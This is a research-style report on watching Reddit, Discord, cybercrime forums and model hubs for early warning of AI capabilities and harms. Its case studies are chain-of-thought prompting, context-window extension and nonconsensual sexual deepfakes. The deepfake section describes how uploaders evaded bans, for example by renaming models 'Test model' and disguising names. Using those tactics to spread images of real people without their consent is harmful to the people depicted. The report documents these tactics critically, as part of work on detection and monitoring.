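# Hobbyist forums and model hubs as early warning of new AI capabilities and harms

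## What counts as early warning, and which sites are watched

People who experiment with artificial intelligence (AI) for pleasure, curiosity or profit tend to gather online. They trade techniques on Reddit, Discord, anonymous imageboards and cybercrime forums, and share AI models on model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai where anyone can upload or download a model. Several new uses and abuses of AI appeared in these places before newspapers or governments took much notice. University researchers, security companies and AI developers have therefore begun to watch these sites for early warning, much as health departments watch pharmacy sales for the first sign of an outbreak. A warning is useful if it comes early enough for somebody to act on it and from a source that is right often enough for people to keep trusting it.

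Much of what hobbyists do depends on open-weight models, whose weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download, run and modify. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further on new data. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms in much the same way. Whether a model is downloaded or hosted matters for early warning because a company can patch or withdraw its own chatbot but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

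### The sites and what they show

Reddit is the easiest to read. It has some 450 million weekly users and more than 100,000 active subreddits, forums that each keep to one subject, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of complaints about AI. Most subreddits are open to anyone, and every post carries a date, votes and comments. The number of posts varies enormously. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the main ChatGPT subreddit, a median of 107 a day, which one person could read. Rowe and colleagues collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 subreddits over 18 months, more than 10,000 a day, and used a language model to sort them.

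Neither collection is complete. Dai and colleagues left out deleted and removed posts, and those with fewer than two comments. The comment threshold is a sensible way to filter out spam, but it would also drop the first mention of something new if nobody replied. Rowe and colleagues could see only some of the comments, so they used none. Moderators presumably remove the worst material first, so a researcher who arrives a year later sees a milder forum than its readers did.

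Imageboards such as 4chan are also open, but users post anonymously and threads soon disappear. Observers can see text, pictures and timestamps but no votes, and they depend on whatever archives others have kept.

Discord and Telegram are partly closed, since many Discord servers require an invitation and Telegram has private groups as well as public channels. Watching them at scale takes money. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) relied on Flare Systems, a Canadian security company. In November 2025 Flare was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 cybercrime forums and 29 marketplaces, along with more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels. The researchers doubt that even the best-endowed universities could build and maintain anything similar.

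Some cybercrime forums, such as HackForums, cater to beginners, while others, such as Exploit.in and XSS, admit people only by invitation or after vetting. Thread dates also need care, since Dupont and colleagues had to use the day Flare's software first found each thread.

Model hubs keep the tidiest records. Hugging Face, the largest, held 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026 (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Best*). More than 730,000 had appeared in the previous six months, or about 4,000 a day. A model's entry gives its upload date, downloads, likes, and tags for details such as language, licence and task. A tag can also name the parent model, which lets observers draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) did this with 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives over several generations.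 These links let a monitor see how quickly people are adapting a new model, and for what, before anyone writes about the results.

The gaps in these records fall in awkward places for early warning:

- **Dates.** Upload dates are accurate only from 2 March 2022. Hugging Face gave every older model that same date, as Laufer and colleagues found.
- **Family links.** Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, warn that inconsistent labels may have hidden some fine-tunes from their count. An uploader with something to hide has an extra reason to leave the parent out.
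- **Download history.** The site publishes no day-by-day history of a model's downloads. Bhandari and colleagues began keeping their own daily record in September 2024.
- **Deleted models.** *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) draws on Hugging Face's internal download logs, yet it covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data. A model that the site had taken down for causing harm would be missing.

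Popularity is a weak guide as well. Wu and colleagues excluded every model less than 180 days old because its downloads and likes might not have settled, but new models are the ones an early-warning system most needs to judge. Among 967,002 older models of a reasonable size, only 66,909 had at least two likes. Among those, downloads and likes agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean identical rankings). Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads, so a harmful fine-tune with a few hundred devoted users would hardly show up in download counts.

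### Why enthusiasts might be early, and why they might mislead

The people on these sites include hobbyists who train models at home, ordinary users with a complaint or a question, and criminals looking for tools. The reason to expect any of them to be early comes largely from Everett Rogers, an American sociologist who studied how innovations spread and grouped people by when they adopt them. Dupont and colleagues, who apply his scheme to cybercriminals, give the usual proportions. Innovators (2.5% of the population) like trying untested things and tolerate uncertainty. Early adopters (13.5%) choose more carefully, and their peers respect their opinion. The early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and the laggards (16%) follow in that order. Plotted over time, the total number of adopters forms an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. If hobbyist forums attract people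 who take up new things early, someone monitoring them can see a practice while it is still rare. AI fits the theory fairly well, because Rogers held that people adopt an innovation more readily when they can try it and see what others have done with it, and free models and forum screenshots let them do both.

This supports less than it seems to, because Rogers's categories are ideal types and the percentages are only indicative. A bigger problem is that nobody can say for certain who the innovators were until the innovation has spread. Enthusiasts also try many things that the majority never takes up, so a new habit on a forum is only weak evidence that everyone will have it next year.

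People also post selectively, about what seems new to them or stirs strong feelings, as Dai and colleagues stress. Posts about programming became rarer on the ChatGPT subreddit over three years. Two likely reasons are that programming with ChatGPT had become routine and that programmers had moved to more specialised subreddits. Anyone who measured use by the number of posts would have concluded that people were giving up programming with ChatGPT.

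On cybercrime forums, the more common problem is that sellers exaggerate. Skilled members may also keep their best knowledge to themselves, and an unknown number of posters are undercover analysts. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, educated and American, so a fraud aimed at pensioners might well appear in many police reports before anyone posted about it there.

### From first trace to recognition

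Claims that a forum "saw it first" often treat several dates as one. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, avoids this by splitting the delay in responding to an outbreak into dated steps: exposure, symptoms, the first purchase of medicine or visit to a doctor, the capture of the data, the automated alert, the investigation and finally the intervention. A system that saves time at one step can lose all of it at the next.

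An invented case shows how this carries over to AI.

| Date | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A hobbyist posts a voice-cloning tool on a subreddit, and someone jokes about ringing a grandmother with it | First trace |
| 24 March | A monitor finds a cluster of posts about fooling relatives by telephone and flags it | Alert |
| 12 May | A national newspaper reports the fraud | Recognition |
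| 2 June | Banks are receiving hundreds of complaints a week | Widespread harm |

The first trace is the earliest surviving dated post or upload that shows a capability or harm, which may have appeared earlier. The alert is when a monitor flags the trace as worth attention, or could have done so with the data then available. Recognition is the date on which the press, researchers, companies or officials publicly acknowledge the capability or harm. Lead time runs from alert to recognition, which is 49 days in this case. It excludes the three weeks before the alert because a single joke among thousands of posts did not warn anyone.

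Usable lead time, the stricter measure, is the time from the alert to widespread harm, here 70 days, minus the time needed to verify and respond. If an analyst needs two weeks to confirm the fraud and the banks then need six weeks to change their telephone checks, that takes 56 days and leaves 14. If the banks needed ten weeks, the usable lead time would be minus 14 days, and the warning would have come too late even though its lead time was still 49 days.

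The definition of an alert includes the words "or could have done so", so it covers alerts reconstructed after the fact, which need careful handling. For example, Dai and colleagues show in a June 2026 paper that their monitoring method could have picked up growing emotional attachment to ChatGPT in October 2024, about six months before the subject was widely discussed in public. This is good evidence that the signal was in the data, but not that anybody would have believed it. Reconstructions can also accidentally use information that nobody had at the time. The vote and comment counts in the same study date from January 2026, so they are fine for a history of the forum but not for reconstructing an earlier alert.

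### Precision, recall and false alarms

Precision, which epidemiologists call predictive value positive, is the share of flagged items that are real. Recall, which they call sensitivity, is the share of real items that the monitor flags. A monitor can have excellent recall and still be wrong about most of the items it flags, because when real items are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real finds.

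Suppose that 1,000 topics come up on the watched sites in a month and 10 of them matter. The monitor catches 9 of the 10, a recall of 90%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. The analysts therefore receive about 59 alerts, of which 9 are real, and precision is about 15%. In general, if *p* is the share of topics that matter, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless topics wrongly flagged, then

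precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p*. If only one topic in 1,000 mattered, the same monitor would have a precision of under 2%. Buehler and colleagues similarly conclude that while bioterrorist attacks remain extremely unlikely, predictive value will stay near zero however good the system. Cutting the false flags from 5% to 1% in the original example would raise precision to nearly half. A stricter threshold might achieve that but would reduce recall somewhat, whereas a better method or a new kind of data can improve either precision or recall without reducing the other.

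False alarms take up analysts' time. If each alert takes an analyst a day to check, 59 a month is full-time work for nearly three people. Buehler and colleagues also want evaluators to ask whether false alarms ever left a health department too complacent or worn out to respond to a real outbreak.

The same arithmetic applies to published scores. Rowe and colleagues report a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97 for the filter that picked out posts about AI harm. They checked 50 posts that the filter had flagged and 50 that it had not, and the scores correspond to 35 correct flags and one missed post. But the filter flagged only about a tenth of the 5.7 million posts. If it missed one in fifty of the remaining posts, as in the sample, it missed roughly 100,000 posts about harm, and recall would be nearer 80%. One missed post is too little evidence to establish either recall figure. The filter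 also only had to detect whether a post describes an AI harm, which is easier than a warning system's task because many such posts don't point to anything new.

Both measures require a count of failures, which people can't reconstruct from memory. Hindsight selection means judging a source by its remembered successes without counting its false alarms and misses. In the worked example, a journalist looking back after a year would find about a hundred topics that the monitor flagged before they became important, and would have no reason to look for the 600 flagged topics that came to nothing. Famous cases are already biased in this way, because people remember a forum thread about face-swapped videos only if such videos later became a problem. The remedy that Buehler and colleagues recommend has to begin before the results are known. It is to log every alert and its outcome, and to record how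 each real outbreak came to light, including those that the system caught late or missed.

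## Capabilities that players and hobbyists found before researchers published them

In 2020, players of a text game found a way to make a language model reason better, about 18 months before researchers at Google published a paper on it. In 2023, hobbyists worked out how to make models read longer texts, and Meta published the same idea within days. People remember both cases because they ended well, so using them as examples risks hindsight bias. They still show what the evidence looked like before anyone knew the outcome.

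### A sum in a text adventure

AI Dungeon is a game in which the player types what a character does or says and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020 its subscribers could play on "Dragon", a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 was very large for its time, with 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI's own paper showed that it was bad at arithmetic.

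The fullest account is *NN Inner Monologue*, by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had early access to GPT-3. It reports that in July 2020, AI Dungeon players and other early users noticed that GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when they simply asked for the answer. It could often solve them if the user set up a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the problem step by step. In a separate piece, *GPT-3*, Gwern recalls that one such character was Holo, a wolf-girl from an anime series.

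The trick works because GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces. A problem with several dependent steps may need more computation than the model can do before it produces the first digit of the answer. If the model writes the steps out, it can use its own text as scratch paper. Gwern adds that if each step succeeds with probability *P*, a problem with *n* steps comes out right with probability *P*ⁿ. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% therefore raises the success rate on a five-step problem from 59% to 95%. Gwern speculates that GPT-3 did not write out its working by default because people seldom do so in the kind of text it had learned to imitate.

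Enthusiasts shared such discoveries quickly. Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020), a July post on an economics blog, is a reader's email about AI Dungeon players who used the game to talk to GPT-3 about subjects outside the game. The email linked to a Reddit thread in which one player claimed to have got GPT-3 to write code, teach pharmacology, compose poetry and translate Chinese. On 17 July, Gwern (2020) told GPT-3 users on Twitter that most of the model's apparent failures had gone away with a better prompt. His post received nearly 100,000 views, by Twitter's count.

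Some users adapted the reasoning trick to new problems. In a post listed in Gwern's bibliography, one user who had seen an AI Dungeon example about maths tried the same approach on parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The user had to explain how to count the 1s, after which GPT-3 managed "decently", though it was "kinda confused". Another user had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in brackets. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* described adding up a list with two AI Dungeon sessions, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep the running total. The poster called the idea "un-original". It worked, with some trouble on larger sums.

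*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is the academic paper that made the technique famous. It appeared in January 2022. Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. One sample question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples that gave only the answers, but after seeing worked examples it subtracted, added and answered 9. They tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, worked examples raised the share of problems solved by Google's largest model, PaLM, from 18% to 57%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained specially for the task and paired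 with a second model to check its answers.

Wei and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations, which forum posts had not done, and found that the written steps themselves seemed to matter. To test whether the model just needed more computation, they had it print a row of dots before answering, and it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. To test whether the worked examples only helped the model retrieve relevant facts, they moved the reasoning after the answer, and the gain vanished again. Having the model write only an equation did not help much on GSM8K either.

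### Who was first, and at what

It seems fairly certain that players were using the trick well before Google's paper, but the exact date is less certain. The July 2020 email and tweet are about prompting in general, and neither mentions working through a sum. Gwern's two pages do, but Gwern has revised both over the years, and *NN Inner Monologue* now refers to practice "as of 2023". Dating the first trace would require the original posts and their timestamps.

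The players have a weaker claim to the underlying idea. Wei and colleagues trace it to work by Ling and colleagues in 2017, who trained a model from scratch to produce intermediate steps in ordinary language. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* traces a similar history through two 2021 papers, one by Cobbe and colleagues and one by Nye and colleagues, who called the intermediate steps "scratchpads". The players discovered that a general-purpose model could produce such steps without extra training, given a suitable conversation. Academic credit has mostly gone to others. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey of the field, attributes chain-of-thought prompting to the Google group and mentions scratchpads as a forerunner.

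The journalist Alex Reisner gives the players much more credit, summarising an April 2026 article in *The Atlantic* as showing that the AI industry "is just copying a trick" that gamers on 4chan invented in 2020. A claim of copying, and not just that the gamers were first, needs evidence that somebody at Google got the idea from them. Independent rediscovery seems more likely, because telling a student to show their working is a familiar idea, and researchers who wanted a model to do school maths would probably have tried it anyway. Gwern also uses the word "rediscovered", although in inverted commas.

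People were posting about the trick in public, and according to Gwern, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely. Some people in AI safety have claimed that those who knew about it deliberately kept it from spreading because publicity would speed up AI development. A few individuals may well have kept quiet for that reason, but researchers' lack of interest in gaming forums explains the delay at least as well.

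The usual figure of 18 months also depends on what counts as recognition. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021) listed "serial reasoning" among its keywords. If this paper counts, the lead shrinks to about seven months. The Google group cited it, but for the separate point that results vary with the wording of a prompt. January 2022 is a better date for when the field as a whole took notice.

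### What an observer could have concluded in 2020

In July 2020, AI Dungeon gave readers of these forums a poor picture of what GPT-3 could do. The game's developers had trained its GPT-3 model, Dragon, further on adventure stories, filtered its output and let it see only about the last 1,000 tokens of the conversation. To stop people using the game as a back door to GPT-3, the first reply to a custom prompt always came from the much weaker GPT-2, as Gwern points out, and many players did not know this.

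Testing GPT-3 through AI Dungeon could make it look worse than it was. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent sceptics, ran many questions through AI Dungeon to find ones GPT-3 got wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay tried the failures on GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

The game could also make the model look more capable than it was. Players posted their best conversations, and a patient player could supply much of the reasoning through leading questions. One commenter on the LessWrong post warned that the examples most likely to spread would be those in which the human's contribution was hardest to see. Another tried to reproduce the results in the post and in the Reddit thread that had impressed Marginal Revolution's reader, and got nothing nearly as good. The poster replied that the commenter had probably given up too soon. That may have been right, but the same reply could be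 made to anyone who fails to reproduce a claim.

Gwern's motto for the problem was that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Even many bad answers may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. In arithmetic, a single correct answer may not prove ability either, since a model can reach it by luck or with a nudge from the player. The obvious test would have been to ask a hundred multiplication problems directly, then through a dialogue with a fixed script, and count the correct answers each way. This was perhaps a day's work for someone with access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI was still granting access case by case.

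An observer without access might have tried the experiment on a model that anyone could download, such as GPT-2. The experiment would have failed, and the observer would have wrongly dismissed the report. Wei and colleagues found that writing out the steps helped only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly.

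From the evidence then available, a careful observer could have concluded that GPT-3 was better at multi-step problems than it had appeared in OpenAI's published tests, and that somebody with access should measure how much better. That alert would have been valuable, but the evidence did not justify predicting that developers would routinely train models to reason this way, as Gwern reports they were doing by 2023. It also did not justify the Marginal Revolution reader's conclusion that future textbooks might date the emergence of "preliminary AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to 2020 or 2021. The reader had previously expected AGI to take another 20 to 50 years.

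The software designer and researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, draws a different lesson from the delay. By his count, the GPT-3 paper had been out for 19 months before researchers showed how much more capable such models were than they had thought. If so, no company can be confident that tests before release will reveal everything a model can do. I think this is the case's best argument for watching hobbyists, because it holds even if the Google group learned nothing from the players. Thousands of people experimenting with a released model will try odd things that its testers did not.

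Hobbyists will also report a great deal that leads nowhere. Gwern's GPT-3 page lists other reports from the summer of 2020. Users said that GPT-3 could match emoji to plausible colour codes, summarise films in emoji, write web-page code from a description, operate a web browser and attach source links to its answers. Several of these, though not the emoji tasks, now look like early signs of what was to come, but in July 2020 they were all just impressive screenshots. Gwern also chose what seemed worth showing, so the list leaves out most of the reports that led nowhere.

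Nobody seems to have counted how many of the claims about new abilities on GPT-3 forums in 2020 held up. A count would have to include every such claim in a sample, such as a month of posts on a few subreddits, rather than only the claims that turned out to be right.

### Longer context windows in June 2023

By 2023 many hobbyists were running language models on their own computers, and the most popular were Meta's LLaMA models. These had a context window of 2,048 tokens, which means they could take in about 1,500 words at once. That is too few for a long conversation or a chapter of a book.

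The limit had to do with how LLaMA represents word order. Its attention mechanism, the part that decides which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one, compares lists of *d* = 128 numbers. A technique called rotary position embedding groups these numbers into 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a token at position *m*, pair *i* turns through

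*m* · *b*^(−2*i*/*d*) radians,

where *i* runs from 0 to 63 and the base *b* is 10,000. The pairs behave rather like the hands of a clock. The fastest hand (*i* = 0) goes round once every six tokens or so and helps to separate neighbouring words. The slowest (*i* = 63) needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn and so registers long distances. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their positions matters.

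During training on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the slowest-rotating part of the model's position encoding turned only about 14 degrees. At position 8,192 it reaches 54 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training, and the model's output deteriorates.

In June 2023, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev, who was training a model called SuperHOT, posted a simple solution, which was to divide every position by *s*, the ratio of the new length to the old. To go from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, *s* is 4, so position 8,192 becomes 2,048 and position 1 becomes 0.25. This brings every angle back into the range used in training. Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta published the same method that month as Position Interpolation. EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of a Discord server, credits both in its guide to these methods.

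Interpolation slows all the hands by the same factor, so neighbouring tokens that used to be 57 degrees apart on the fastest hand are now only 14 degrees apart. The model needs further training to adjust to this, normally on 1 to 10 billion tokens according to EleutherAI, and it then does slightly worse on short texts.

A user called bloc97 soon suggested an alternative on r/LocalLLaMA, a subreddit for people who run models at home. It leaves the positions alone and raises the base from *b* to

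*b* · *s*^(*d*/(*d*−2)).

For *b* = 10,000, *d* = 128 and *s* = 4, the new base is about 40,900. The fastest hand keeps its speed because its exponent is zero, and any base raised to the power of zero is 1. The slowest hand's exponent is −(*d*−2)/*d*, which cancels the fraction in the exponent of *s*, so this hand turns exactly *s* times more slowly. The hands in between slow down by less than that. The table shows how many tokens each hand needs for a full turn.

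| Method (*s* = 4) | Fastest hand | Middle hand (*i* = 32) | Slowest hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 6.3 | 628 | 54,400 |
| Position Interpolation | 25 | 2,513 | 217,600 |
| Higher base | 6.3 | 1,270 | 217,600 |

The post called this "NTK-aware" scaling, after the neural tangent kernel. This mathematical theory suggests that networks have difficulty learning fine detail if their inputs lack high frequencies. According to the post's title, the method allowed a context of more than 8,000 tokens without further training and with minimal loss of quality.

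Other hobbyists tested that promise at once. In *Implement customizable RoPE*, a programmer called jxy proposed adding both methods to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and posted rough measurements. A base of 40,000 should have nearly quadrupled the context, but it extended it by a factor of only 2.6, to about 5,300 tokens. So the method worked without training, though not as well as the formula implied. Georgi Gerganov, who runs the project, was reluctant to adopt anything yet because there were "new RoPE scaling techniques popping up by the hour". He merged the change on 15 July, after users reported that it was working well for them.

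Most of the later improvements came from the same circle. EleutherAI found that bloc97's method worked better than interpolation without further training but worse with it. A proposed fix first appeared publicly as a GitHub pull request (a suggested change to a program's code). The fix leaves a hand's speed unchanged if it turns more than 32 times within the original context, slows it by the full factor *s* if it completes less than one turn, and blends the two treatments in between. Another Reddit post suggested recalculating *s* as the text grows, so that performance on short texts does not suffer.

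YaRN, a method that Bowen Peng and three co-authors published around the start of September, combines the GitHub fix with a small adjustment that sharpens the model's attention by multiplying the attention scores by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², or about 1.3 when *s* is 4. The researchers fitted that formula to their results on Llama 2 and did not derive it from theory.

Developers quickly used these ideas in released models. kaiokendev's SuperHOT add-ons used interpolation to reach 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and LongChat used it to reach 16,000, as jxy notes. YaRN extended the context of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, the latter to 128,000 tokens. Raising the base didn't require a new model, since anyone with llama.cpp could do it by changing a setting.

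### Eighteen months against a few days

An observer watching the forums would have learned about Position Interpolation a few days early at most. Meta's researchers could hardly have run their experiments in the time since kaiokendev's post, so they must already have been working on the method when the hobbyist published first. bloc97's method is a better example of a forum being ahead of the literature, because it was originally published in a Reddit post, about two months before the YaRN paper.

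The two episodes differ most in how easily other people could check the claims. In 2020 the evidence was conversations from a game that ran on an altered version of a model few people could use directly. By 2023 hobbyists had the model's weights, a one-line formula and a standard metric, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Both they and professional researchers could test a claim in an evening and post the numbers.

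Long lead times may therefore be less useful than they seem. Researchers took so long to publish the players' trick partly because it was hard to verify, and anyone who wanted to act on it would have faced the same difficulty. If anyone can confirm a claim overnight, checking uses up less of the lead time, but the lead time is probably shorter to begin with.

Users continue to report surprising abilities in models that are already on sale. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2025 piece by the programmer Simon Willison about watching OpenAI's o3 model work out where a photograph was taken. It also lists a 2026 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who reports that AI can identify her as the author from only 150 words. Both abilities matter for privacy. But Willison and Piper are established writers who published under their own names, so their reports brought the abilities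 to public attention. Someone monitoring forums would have added something only if they had found an earlier post by a person with no audience and had a reason to believe it.

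## Sexual deepfakes, from a subreddit to model hubs

A sexual deepfake is a fake pornographic image or video of a real person, almost always made without their consent. AI is used either to put the person's face on another body or to generate the whole scene. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted as "deepfakes" in late 2017 and whose face-swapped videos of actresses led to a subreddit, r/deepfakes. Researchers took about 18 months to publish the reasoning trick that AI Dungeon players had found, but reporters noticed r/deepfakes within weeks. Even so, the United States had no federal law against publishing such images until May 2025.

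### From Reddit to MrDeepFakes

The journalist Samantha Cole wrote about the videos for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, in December 2017. Someone monitoring Reddit that autumn could have found them a few weeks before her article at most. Reddit banned the subreddit in February 2018, and part of the community moved to MrDeepFakes, a new website with a library of videos and a forum where members traded technical advice and paid each other for custom work. According to earlier research cited in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), such bans made members distrust mainstream platforms and the press, and they came to see MrDeepFakes as the only place to get technical help.

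MrDeepFakes had fairly little activity in its first few years. Google searches for deepfake pornography began to rise in early 2021, and uploads and paid requests on the site rose with them.

Han and colleagues surveyed the site in October and November 2023. They used software to record titles, tags, view counts and forum posts from its public pages, without downloading any videos. They found 42,986 videos from 1,880 uploaders, with more than 1.5 billion views in total and a median of 14,300 views per video. Over 90% of the videos named the person they depicted, so the researchers could count 3,803 people. They looked up the 1,942 who appeared most often, who accounted for over 95% of the videos. Of these people, 95.3% were women, and most were actors or musicians.

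The site's rules allowed only celebrities, defined as people with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch, or 200,000 on TikTok. Moderators barely enforced this. Of the 1,942 people, 271 (14%) fell far short of the threshold, and 29 had no online presence that the researchers could find. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, who had little or no following. One buyer asked for a video of someone described as the buyer's partner, and later thanked the seller for making it from a few photographs and delivering it within a week.

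The true share of obscure targets could be higher than 14%, because the researchers did not look up the people who appeared least often, who are probably less famous. It could also be lower, because some of the people they did look up may have deleted their accounts after finding themselves on the site.

In 2023, making a good deepfake video still took skill. Sellers on the forum asked $87.50 on average, and moderators warned buyers that anything under about $50 would look bad. But one of the forum's leading members had already said that newer tools were helping people with little time or skill make money from fakes, and that the fakes no longer had to be of celebrities. Both changes soon appeared elsewhere.

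### Models of real people

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from written descriptions. Users soon began to fine-tune it on photographs of particular people. Most used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and stores the results of the training in a small add-on file. Model hubs offered these files for download, whereas MrDeepFakes offered finished videos. Anyone who downloads a file can make as many new pictures of the person as they like.

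Civitai, which became the most popular hub for image models, opened in November 2022. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that the first model tagged "Celebrity" appeared the same month. They searched Civitai's database for every model with that tag and found 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads in all. From an initial check, they concluded that almost all of these models were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. Some of the people were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

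The widely quoted figure that 96% of such models depict women comes from a smaller analysis. Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 fine-tunes of two popular model families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. The tags were also skewed, with 6,883 "Celebrity" models tagged "female" and 99 tagged "male", but most models had neither tag.

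Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached nearly the same total by a different method. They counted the add-ons that Civitai's records flag as a "person of interest", meaning that they imitate real people, and found 33,804, or 15% of all add-ons on the site. Many uploaders had disguised names by replacing letters with digits. After decoding these and merging duplicates, the researchers had 16,078 names.

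The two totals differ by less than 2%, which is reassuring, but both methods would miss a model that nobody had labelled. Civitai could also have used the flag to make the count itself at any time.

Download figures are harder to interpret. The "Celebrity" models averaged about 430 downloads each, but that does not show how many people downloaded them, since one collector may take hundreds of models. Downloads also do not measure use, since a downloader might make thousands of pictures or none. The count omits copies that people share privately.

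The figures also don't show how many of the models people used for pornography. Only 77 of the 34,439 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work), while 4,998 were tagged "sexy". Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but allowed the models that could produce them, so uploaders had good reason to avoid explicit tags. More models were therefore intended for sexual use than the explicit tags indicate, though presumably not all 34,439.

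Metadata is better at showing when something changed. The number of new models tagged "Celebrity" jumped in August 2024, when another company released a more capable open-weight image model, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new model's add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people. Anyone counting newly tagged models each week could have raised an alert that autumn, months before the study came out.

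Developers could also have used such counts to learn which of their decisions mattered. Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models on web images that included pornography. It filtered out adult content for version 2.0, released in November 2022, and users complained that the new version was useless for nudes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later reported 37,075 fine-tunes of the first generation on Civitai that the site classed as not safe for work, but only 186 of the second. The next major version, from July 2023, had 19,015, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed training on adult content. Differences in model design and users' tastes may explain part of the 200-fold gap between the first two generations, but probably not all of it. Most of this evidence was available through public search by late 2023.

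### Paid requests

Civitai also created a market in October 2023, when it introduced "bounties", which let users offer virtual currency for a model or picture they wanted. The technology news site 404 Media reported soon afterwards, in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, that many of the first requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all women, and at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

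Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, later collected 4,847 bounties from roughly the first 14 months. They confirmed that 323 asked for content depicting a real person, of whom 289 were women and 31 were men. Only 24 of these requests were openly sexual, but a buyer could use a model from an innocuous request for any purpose. Bounties paid five or six dollars on average.

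Civitai prohibited requests for real people in August 2024, about ten months after the feature appeared. The requests continued, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote up their results. A reporter had found the problem almost immediately by looking at the page. Their later study added the proportions, the trend and evidence that the ban was not working. An outsider could hardly have established these without collecting the requests systematically.

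### What stayed online after the 2025 ban

In April 2025, Civitai stopped people earning money from content that showed real people and made such content harder to find, 404 Media reported. In May it banned models of real people altogether. The company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A rival hub restricted celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Press coverage may have alarmed the payment companies, but the academic counts came too late to have had much influence.

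Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after giving uploaders short notice. By then, users had begun organising on Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the group then uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so that searching for a celebrity there returned nothing. A separate website listed which person each file depicted.

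The reporter found them only because Wagner and Cetinic had kept a list of the deleted models with their hashes, digital fingerprints that stay the same when a file is renamed. A researcher who started after the ban and searched by tag, as Hawkins and colleagues had done, would have missed nearly all of them. Hugging Face was slow to act even after people had pointed the models out. Kamachee and colleagues note that some stayed up for almost five months.

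In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models whose listings openly advertised something the hubs' own rules prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026, they had found 23,947. This definition of harm is broad and includes intellectual property infringement, which accounted for more than a third of the models. About 12% of the total had been banned from their original site but were still available through an archive. Many models had appeared in the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

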